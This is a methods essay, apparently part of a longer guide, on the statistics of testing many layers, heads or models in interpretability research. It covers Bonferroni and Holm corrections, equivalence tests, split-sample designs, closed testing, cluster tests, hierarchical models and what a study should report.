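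Similar ambiguity appears in real models. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) used an automated method to find circuits for continuing a repeated sequence of tokens. A circuit is a small set of connections that can carry out a task without the rest of the network. In Pythia-1.4B, three searches on inputs of the same kind found circuits that shared only 21–27% of their connections but performed equally well on one another's test data. A paper based on one search could have presented any of the three as the mechanism.

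Some researchers expect better methods to solve these problems, but *Dead Salmons* argues that many of the improvements so far, such as limits on a probe's complexity and random baselines, are statistical remedies under other names. Others hold that a network implements one true algorithm, however hard it is to find. The paper doesn't dispute this, but notes that the evidence still has to single that algorithm out. Preferring the simplest explanation helps in some cases, but not with nodes A and B. Another reply is that an explanation only needs to be useful in practice. The paper accepts this goal but notes that a test of usefulness also needs a baseline. It exempts exploratory work that only generates hypotheses.

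The argument weakens some claims about layers more than others. In the paper's view, the effect of a fully specified intervention is still a well-defined quantity, so the average effect of patching layer 11 has one correct value, and using more pairs would give a better estimate of it. The claim that layer 11 is *where* the model uses identity goes further, because other layers could carry the same information.

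### Losing significance is not evidence of no effect

No type of group passed the pair-level sweep, but this does not show that the model ignores demographic identity. By the earlier calculation, a test on 12 pairs with 80% power at one layer has about 23% power after Bonferroni correction over 32 layers. If each of the six types had an effect of that size at one layer, and the types were independent, about one study in five would still miss all six effects.

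Comparing a significant result with a non-significant one is also risky. Robbani contrasts two types of identity. Race and ideology has a significant effect at layer 11, while education and income has no significant effect at any layer, although the model represents those groups well. At layer 11, the t statistics are 3.22 and 0.75, and the average effects are 0.93 and 0.22 standard deviations. The difference is only about 1.6 standard errors (p ≈ 0.12). Education and income also had the largest raw shift of any type at one of its layers. The evidence that the model uses one type of identity and not the other is therefore weak.

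To argue that an effect is absent, a researcher needs an equivalence test. The researcher first chooses a margin Δ, the smallest effect that would matter. The null hypothesis is that the true effect is at least that large, in either direction. The usual method is to split this into two null hypotheses, that the effect is Δ or more and that it is −Δ or less, and run a one-sided test of each. The researcher concludes that the effect is negligible only if each test rejects its null hypothesis. Hemerik explains that the two tests need no correction for multiple comparisons because the effect cannot be above Δ and below −Δ at once, so at most one of the null hypotheses can be true.

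For n pairs with average effect x̄ and standard deviation s, *Optimal testing of equivalence hypotheses* gives the condition for success as

$$|\bar{x}| < \Delta - t\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{n}}$$

With 12 pairs and a 5% level, the critical value of t is 1.80. Even if the average effect is exactly zero, the margin must exceed 0.52 standard deviations, and it must be about 0.9 for 80% power. The claim that no layer matters needs no correction either, but it requires a larger margin because all 32 tests must succeed. If the layers are independent, that margin is about 1.3 standard deviations for 80% power.

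For education and income at layer 11, the data rule out an effect larger than about 0.73 standard deviations toward the donor group's answers. An average effect of 0.6 would have been significant in the fixed-layer test, so the data don't rule out effects large enough to count as a finding.

A figure such as 0.73 comes from the data, so it shows which effects the study can exclude but not whether the rest are negligible. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) makes this distinction for its own null results and treats those with wide bounds as inconclusive. *Making two action heads agree* (2026) shows one way to choose a margin in advance. Its controls, which had no true effect, gave values up to 1.44% on its scale, and the weakest mechanism it regarded as real gave 5.93%, so it set the margin at 2%.

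Equivalence tests are also useful in large studies, where even a trivial effect can be statistically significant. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) has more than 11,000 paired trials, so it reports the narrowest equivalence margin that the effect fits within.

The measurement must also be sensitive enough to detect an effect. In *What Would Falsify It?* (2026), an intervention on a small Qwen model left the generated text unchanged in 1,126 of 1,164 cases. The model always wrote its most likely next token, so the intervention could shift the probabilities without changing the text. The paper warns that a confidence interval from 0 to 0 reflects this coarse measure and is not evidence of equivalence.

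Makou and colleagues ran into several of these difficulties when they tested whether circuits specialise in common or rare tokens. They measured how much the connections found only with one kind of token improved accuracy on that kind and on the others. In the main test, the gain was 1.6 to 2.9 percentage points larger on the matching kind, a significant difference in all five models. When they disabled the rest of the network in a different way, the difference was no longer significant, and they took this as evidence against specialisation. In the three largest models, however, the estimated difference had grown to between 5 and 7 points, and it lost significance because the results were noisier.

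The researchers report that their main test had 80% power to detect an advantage of 1.3 to 2.6 points, depending on the model. They call this estimate approximate because the 15 comparisons per model come from just three sets of data. As a positive control, they trained small transformers on a task that requires two different rules. Their method found separate circuits for the two rules, so it can detect specialisation when the difference is large.

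## Designs that need fewer or cheaper tests

A researcher can often recover lost power by planning fewer tests. Suppose one layer of a 32-layer model has a real effect, and the sample gives a single two-sided test 80% power to detect it. Bonferroni correction over all 32 layers lowers that power to 36%. The table shows the power of other designs with the same sample. Its figures come from the normal power formula used earlier. These figures and those below assume independent layers unless otherwise noted.

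| Design | Power if the guess behind it is right | Power if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| All 32 layers, Bonferroni | 36% | No guess needed |
| One layer named in advance | 80% | None |
| Five layers named in advance | 59% | None |
| Half the prompts to pick a layer, half to test it | 51% | None |
| Four bands of eight layers | 62% | 7% |

### Naming one layer in advance

The simplest design is to choose a layer from earlier data, record the choice, and test only that layer on new prompts. The chance of a false positive is 5% without correction, but the study gives no evidence about the other 31 layers. The single test has 80% power if the chosen layer is the right one, compared with 36% when all 32 layers are tested with correction. Testing one layer is therefore at least as likely to detect the effect if the choice has at least a 45% chance of being right, since 45% of 80% is 36%.

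The earlier data should come from the same trained model. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) studied how small language models identify the intended sense of an ambiguous word. It compared training runs of Pythia-14M that differed only in their random starting weights. The ability developed similarly across runs, but the attention heads most responsible for it were in markedly different layers.

Without a pilot, a researcher can fix a depth by rule. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) probed language models for facts about places and historical figures. In the tests that held out whole continents or periods, it used layer 19, at 60% depth, for every probe. Choosing the layer by its score on the training data would have let the held-out continents influence the choice, because that data included items from every continent.

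*Before the Word* (2026), a study of how small models represent a thing's name from its description, fixed a range of 40–75% depth for one hypothesis. Reusing the range from another hypothesis, as originally planned, would have made this test depend on the other's results. The study's plan was an internal file frozen with a cryptographic hash, a short code that changes if anyone edits the file. Outsiders need a dated public copy of the hash to know when the file was frozen.

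### Splitting the prompts

When no earlier data exist, a researcher can create some by dividing the sample:

1. Split the units of replication at random into two halves.
2. Explore the first half freely, and pick one layer.
3. Test that layer once on the second half, at the 0.05 level.

If the researcher chooses a layer using only the first half of the data and tests it on the second half, the false-positive rate is 5% regardless of how they chose. Testing on half the data lowers the power from 80% to 51%. That is still higher than Bonferroni's 36%, but only if the researcher chose the right layer.

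Choosing a layer with half the prompts and testing it on the other half usually picks the wrong layer. With half the prompts, the expected result for the layer with a real effect is about two standard errors from zero, and the largest of 31 chance results is typically further out than that. The real layer ranks first only about 38% of the time, so the whole procedure succeeds in 19% of studies, about half as often as Bonferroni. Splitting beats Bonferroni only if the researcher picks the right layer at least 71% of the time. Testing the best three layers on the second half doesn't beat Bonferroni either, because correcting for three tests leaves 34% power even if the real layer is certain to be among them.

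Splitting the data is the worse choice when the researcher can list every test in advance. It is most useful when they can't, for example because they adjusted the prompts, the token position and the measure of success after each look at the data. Those choices can't be counted, so no correction can account for them, but testing on fresh data removes the need to count them.

*Before the Choice* (Sion, 2026) used a strict version with two separate datasets. Sion tested whether a model's activations just before an answer contain information about the path it did not choose through a small symbolic maze. On the first dataset, Sion compared 17 depths, two probe sizes, four penalty strengths and three random seeds, for a total of 408 fits. Sion then froze the best settings and scored the final probe once on sealed data. The probe identified the unchosen path in both members of a pair in 2.0% of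 293 pairs, compared with 2.8% expected from random guessing and 19.5% for a simple baseline that used features of the text and the model's choice.

The 408 fits needed no correction because none of them used the sealed data. But freezing the probe also preserved its faults. Sion later found that the probe's representation of the possible answers was too crude to recover even some labels printed in the prompt. The negative result is therefore evidence against this probe and doesn't settle whether the model represents unchosen paths.

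Splitting a very small sample may leave too little data in each half. Five seeds are too few to split at all. With twelve prompt pairs, each half has six, and a sign-flip test on six pairs is significant only if all six differences have the same sign.

*Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets* (2026) split its items 200 times so that the result would depend less on any one split. Each time, it chose the best layer, site and token positions for patching on one set of items and measured the effect on the rest. Repeating the split gives a steadier estimate and shows how often the choice changes. But the held-out sets overlap, so the 200 results are not independent replications, and the share of splits with a positive effect is not a p-value.

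### Grouping layers into bands

If the effect probably extends over many layers, the researcher can average each prompt's result within four bands of eight layers and correct for four tests. Power is then about 62% if the effect fills a band and the noise is the same in all eight layers. It is higher if the noise differs between layers, because averaging cancels some of it.

If only one of the eight layers in a band shows the effect, averaging it with the other seven reduces power to 7%, or even less when the layers share noise. When the noise is fully shared, about six of the eight layers must show the effect for testing bands to have as much power as testing single layers with a Bonferroni correction.

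A significant result for a band supports a claim about that band only. To name single layers safely, a researcher must still correct for all 32, even after testing bands. Suppose each of the four bands contained one layer with a real effect, and the researcher tested the eight layers in each band, correcting only for eight. This would test the 28 layers without a real effect at a level of 0.05/8, with a 16% chance of at least one false positive.

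Leckie, Todd and Foster (2026), in *Signatures of semantic search in the activations of large language models*, asked five models to list animals and looked for signs in the activations that a model was about to switch category, for example from farm animals to sea animals. For one comparison, they reduced the number of tests by dividing each model's layers into five bands by depth. They reported the statistic from the strongest band, and p was below 0.0001 in three of the four models they could test this way. Multiplying those p-values by five to correct for the choice of band would not have changed their conclusion for those three models.

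The other tests covered only every second layer. In the 32-layer case, halving the number of tests raises Bonferroni's power from 36% to 44% if a tested layer has the effect. That assumption is reasonable for residual-stream probes, since neighbouring layers hold much the same information. It is riskier for single attention heads or for what each layer adds to the residual stream.

### Fixed-order and closed testing

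In a fixed-order design, the researcher lists the layers before seeing any results and tests them in that order, each at the full 0.05 level, stopping at the first non-significant result. A false positive can occur only if the first layer on the list with no real effect gives a significant result, which happens at most 5% of the time. The procedure therefore gives strong control of the family-wise error rate, whatever the dependence between layers.

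However, testing stops at the first nonsignificant result. If the second layer on the list has the effect and the first doesn't, the second is tested only when the first passes by chance, so the power to detect its effect is 4%. If both layers have the effect, power for the second is 64%.

The design suits properties that the residual stream carries forward to later layers. A researcher can test the last layer first and work backwards, and might conclude that layers 20 to 32 all contain the property. A failed test at layer 19 doesn't show that the property is absent there.

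Another plan is to test the whole network first, and to test single layers only if that result is significant. This gives only weak control, because one layer with a strong effect is enough to allow uncorrected tests of all the others. Closed testing fixes this by testing every possible group of layers at the 0.05 level and counting a layer as significant only if every group containing it is significant.

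With three layers there are seven groups. Layer 1 is significant only if the tests reject all four groups that include it: layer 1 alone, layers 1 and 2, layers 1 and 3, and all three layers.

The method needs no further correction for the number of groups. One group consists of exactly the empty layers, and its test wrongly rejects at most 5% of the time. When that test does not reject, no empty layer can be significant, because every empty layer belongs to that group.

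Goeman and Solari applied closed testing to ten body measurements of 22 men to see which ones help predict body mass. A standard selection algorithm chose four, with p-values of 0.036 or less that didn't account for the selection. Closed testing covered all 1,023 possible groups of measurements and rejected the null hypothesis for 626, but the waist was the only single measurement it confirmed. It guaranteed only that at least one of the algorithm's four was relevant. If the researchers had named those four beforehand, it would have guaranteed at least two, so choosing them after seeing the data lowered the guarantee by only one.

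Closed testing tests every possible group of layers, so each extra layer roughly doubles the number of tests. Four bands of layers need 15 tests, but 32 individual layers need about 4.3 billion. Goeman and Solari put the practical limit at 20 to 30 hypotheses. Beyond that, the researcher needs a shortcut such as Holm's procedure, which gives the same answer as closed testing with a Bonferroni test of each group.

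Power depends on how the researcher tests each group. If one of 32 layers has an effect, a test of the average over all 32 detects it only 8% of the time, and no layer can be significant unless that test is. A test that uses the smallest p-value in the group detects the effect much more often. *Discussion of "Multiple Testing for Exploratory Research"* (2011) notes that Bonferroni-type group tests have a reputation for low power but tend to be better at finding individual effects.

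### Clusters of neighbouring layers

Brain researchers who record electrical or magnetic signals face a problem much like a layer sweep. They test hundreds of successive time points, and neighbouring points give similar results. Their usual solution is a cluster-based permutation test, which Rousselet (2024), in *Using cluster-based permutation tests to estimate MEG/EEG onsets*, describes in detail. For layers, it would work as follows:

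1. Test each layer, and mark those that pass an uncorrected threshold such as 0.05.
2. Join neighbouring marked layers into clusters, and add up the test statistics in each cluster.
3. Shuffle the labels in the same way for every layer, repeat the first two steps, and record the largest cluster sum.
4. Repeat the shuffle many times. A real cluster is significant if its sum exceeds 95% of the recorded values.

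A cluster test can detect an effect that spans several layers but is too weak to be significant at any one of them. *Dynamics of scene representations in the human brain*, which used the number of points in a cluster as its statistic, notes that this choice is sensitive to long, weak effects and insensitive to short, strong ones. A cluster test is therefore a poor choice if the effect may be confined to one layer. It also needs locations with a natural order, which the heads within a layer and the features in a dictionary don't have.

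The p-value applies to the cluster as a whole. Sassenhagen and Draschkow, in *Cluster-based permutation tests of MEG/EEG data do not establish significance ...*, warned that researchers often misread such results as showing where or when an effect occurs. *Enhancing reproducibility in developmental EEG research* accepts the statement that two conditions differ significantly, but rejects "we found a significant cluster" between two given time points. By the same standard, a significant cluster at layers 9 to 14 shows that true and false statements produce different activations somewhere in the sweep, but not that layer 9, or any other single layer, distinguishes them.

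Rousselet demonstrated the problem by simulating 20 time points, with a real effect at the last five. As that effect grew, the cluster test's chance of a false positive among the other 15 rose above 5%. The extra false positives all occurred at the point next to the real effect, where chance results could join the real cluster. The simulated noise was independent from point to point. Rousselet expects the errors to spread further when noise is correlated across points, as it usually is in a residual stream.

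The maximum-statistic test and a newer method called cluster depth both kept the rate stable in the same simulation. Cluster depth compares each point with chance results at the same position within a cluster, so every point gets its own p-value.

Even a valid p-value at every layer doesn't show where an effect begins. The claim that truth becomes readable at layer 9 implies that it isn't readable at layer 8. A researcher who supports this claim with separate tests treats a non-significant result at layer 8 as evidence of absence and assumes the two layers differ without testing the difference. Rousselet suggests estimating the change point directly. In his simulations, a simple change-point algorithm located onsets better than any of the methods that test each point.

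### Pulling the estimates together

In *Why we (usually) don't have to worry about multiple comparisons*, Gelman, Hill and Yajima (2009) propose replacing corrections with a *hierarchical model*. They doubt that effects in social science are ever exactly zero, so they see little use in guarding against false positives. They worry more about getting an effect's sign wrong or badly misjudging its size. A hierarchical model moves the estimates toward one another, and the noisiest ones furthest, whereas a correction only widens their intervals.

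For a layer sweep, the model would assume that the true effects of the layers are normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation τ. If layer j has a measured effect y_j with standard error σ, the model's estimate is

$$\hat\theta_j = \frac{\mu/\tau^2 + y_j/\sigma^2}{1/\tau^2 + 1/\sigma^2}$$

Each layer's estimate is a weighted average of the layer's own result and the average over all layers. The researcher estimates μ and τ from the same data. If the layers differ by no more than noise would explain, τ is small and every estimate moves close to μ.

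Gelman and colleagues illustrate this with eight schools that each ran an experiment on coaching for a university entrance test. The largest measured gain was 28 points, with a standard error of 15, and the hierarchical model reduced it to 11. They also simulated 1,000 such studies in which the schools' true effects differed slightly. Ordinary uncorrected comparisons between schools found at least one significant difference in 47% of the studies, and only 63% of the significant differences had the right sign. With the hierarchical model, 5% of the studies had a significant difference, and 89% of those differences had the right sign.

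A hierarchical model can also detect more effects than a correction does. In a programme for premature babies at eight sites, the effects were fairly consistent across sites. When Gelman and colleagues split the results by birth weight, four of the Bonferroni intervals included zero, while none of the hierarchical model's intervals came close to including it.

The model is attractive for layers because it counteracts the exaggeration in the best layer's estimate, which no correction does. But it fits a layer sweep less well than it fits the schools.

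The model assumes the layers are *exchangeable*, meaning that the researcher has no prior reason to expect a larger effect at one layer than at another. Depth is often such a reason, so the model should include it. Gelman and colleagues agree that such prior knowledge belongs in the model and that adding it can be difficult.

The normal distribution also fits poorly when only one effect is real. If one of 32 layers has an effect of 2.8 standard errors and the rest have none, τ is about 0.5 standard errors, and the model would shrink a measured effect of 2.8 to about 0.6. The researcher would probably dismiss the one layer with a real effect. A distribution with heavier tails would shrink that effect less. Gelman and colleagues accept that truly zero effects are plausible in genetics, and a sweep of 1,024 heads may resemble genetics more than education.

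The eight schools had different pupils, whereas all the layers are measured on the same prompts. If an unusual set of prompts raises the measured effect in every layer, the average over layers is also too high, and pulling estimates toward it doesn't remove the error. A model that assumes independent noise would then give intervals that are too narrow.

A hierarchical model doesn't guarantee any particular family-wise error rate. *Using Bayesian statistics in confirmatory clinical trials in the regulatory setting* advises researchers who need that guarantee to choose the model's decision thresholds by simulation before the study. *From mechanism to phenotype*, which discusses trials that test one drug on several small groups of patients, also warns that sparse data make the estimates depend heavily on the model's assumptions.

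Statisticians also disagree about whether the Bayesian approach settles when to adjust for multiple comparisons. Sjölander and Vansteelandt (2019), in *Frequentist versus Bayesian approaches to multiple testing*, argue that it can separate relevant adjustments from irrelevant ones and that the frequentist approach cannot. *Multiple comparisons controversies are about context and costs, not frequentism versus Bayesianism* replies that both approaches require knowing the study's purpose and how much harm each kind of error would do. It argues that Bonferroni correction is justified only where real effects are rare and false positives do far more harm than misses. A hierarchical model is therefore best for estimating how an effect varies with depth, and a corrected test is better for claiming that a particular layer has an effect.

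### More prompts, seeds or models

Extra prompts are often cheap enough that the researcher doesn't need a clever design. Sion spent 75 cents on computing to run 4,800 new prompts through a model with about 31 billion parameters and save activations from every layer. Roughly doubling the original sample restores 80% power to a Bonferroni-corrected sweep of 32 layers.

The researcher can use that second batch either to enlarge the sweep or to confirm the best layer from the first batch separately. Pooling the two batches and applying Bonferroni gives 79% power. Using the first batch to pick a layer and the second to test it gives 53%, because the layer picked is the right one only two-thirds of the time.

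The comparison changes if computing time is the limit and prompts are plentiful. Patching requires a separate run for each layer, so the computation for a second full sweep could instead test the best three layers on more than ten times as many prompts. The real layer is among those three about 85% of the time, and when it is, the second stage would almost certainly detect it.

Testing more prompts on one model cannot show whether a finding holds in other models. *Position* (2026) observes that most circuit analyses use a single model, and often a single checkpoint (a copy saved at one point in training). Training new models is expensive, but some sets of repeated training runs are public. *PolyPythias* (2025) provides runs from ten random seeds at each of five model sizes. With ten seeds, the smallest possible two-sided p-value from a sign-flip test is about 0.002. Bonferroni correction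 over 24 layers raises this to 0.047, so a layer can just pass the 0.05 threshold if its effect has the same sign in all ten seeds. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) acknowledges that most models have no public runs from multiple seeds, and suggests the Pythia and OLMo 2 families to researchers who need them.

The researcher has to decide what would count as the same finding in another model. A layer number may not carry over, as the Pythia-14M runs showed, and a feature's direction may not either. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) compared nine seeds of Pythia-70M and found that their activations differed by what looked like a random rotation. A sparse autoencoder trained on one seed reconstructed another seed's activations worse than a constant guess. After McCann estimated the rotation from a single batch of activations and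 reversed it, the autoencoder worked nearly as well as on its own seed. A researcher who tests a feature in a second seed without this alignment could mistake a change of coordinates for a failed replication.

Attention heads have no fixed counterparts in another architecture, so a replication may have to repeat the whole search. Robbani searched Mistral-7B's 1,024 heads for the best match between activations and survey answers, then repeated the search across Qwen3-8B's 1,152 heads. The second search needs its own correction because it again picks the best of many heads.

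Related models provide less independent evidence than their number suggests. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (2026) tested whether measures of a model's internal representations predict its transfer scores across 21 models. One measure had a correlation of 0.84 with the scores. Shuffling the scores among all the models gave a p-value of 0.0001, but shuffling them only within each model family gave 0.41. The evidence for that measure came mainly from differences between a few families, so the 21 models provided far fewer than 21 independent replications.

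Closed testing can also combine results from separate models. Goeman and Solari give an example with four independent p-values of 0.051, 0.064, 0.097 and 0.108. None is significant alone, but closed testing with a method that combines p-values shows with 95% confidence that at least two of the first three effects are real. If the four p-values came from one pre-chosen test in four unrelated models, the researcher could claim that the effect exists in at least two of the first three models. In a comment on their article, Heller (2011) recommends this kind of lower bound on the number of studies that reproduce a finding.

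### What to report

A full table of results lets readers apply a different correction or notice patterns the paper did not emphasize. Leckie and colleagues list every layer they tested, including those with no significant effect. Their table shows that models usually had weaker activations for the next animal before a switch of category, but that layer 4 of Llama-3.1-8B had a significant difference in the opposite direction, which readers would not have seen if the paper had reported only the best layer.

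The table's column headed "p" contains values already adjusted by Benjamini-Hochberg. At layer 4 of Gemma-2-2B, for example, the test statistic implies a raw p-value of 0.080, but the table gives 0.087, which is 0.080 × 12/11. A reader who took the column for raw values would correct them a second time. Gjølbye and colleagues avoid this by stating that their tables give uncorrected p-values and by naming the models in each family to which they apply Holm's correction.

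Plans also change for good reasons, and a list of changes lets readers judge them. *Before the Word* includes such a list. According to one entry, the researchers replaced a planned comparison after learning the group sizes but before taking any of the measurements it would use.

The template below uses invented results for a hypothetical patching study. Its family of tests includes every test that could have produced the headline result, following the earlier principle.

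| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Locations | All 32 layers, patched at the last token of the prompt |
| Unit and sample size | 40 independently written prompt pairs, with rewordings averaged within each pair |
| Family and reason | All 32 layers, because the abstract would have named whichever layer had the strongest result |
| Decisions made in advance | Layers, token position, measure and correction, in a dated public file, with later changes listed in the appendix |
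| Error rate and correction | Family-wise error rate of 5%, Holm |
| Other analyses tried | Two other prompt wordings, tried only on separate pilot prompts, with their results in the appendix |
| Effect at layer 14 | 0.36, with a 95% interval of 0.17 to 0.55, or 0.04 to 0.68 after Bonferroni over 32 layers |
| p-values at layer 14 | 0.0005 raw, 0.016 Holm-adjusted |
| Other 31 layers | The same figures for each layer, in one table, whether or not they are significant |
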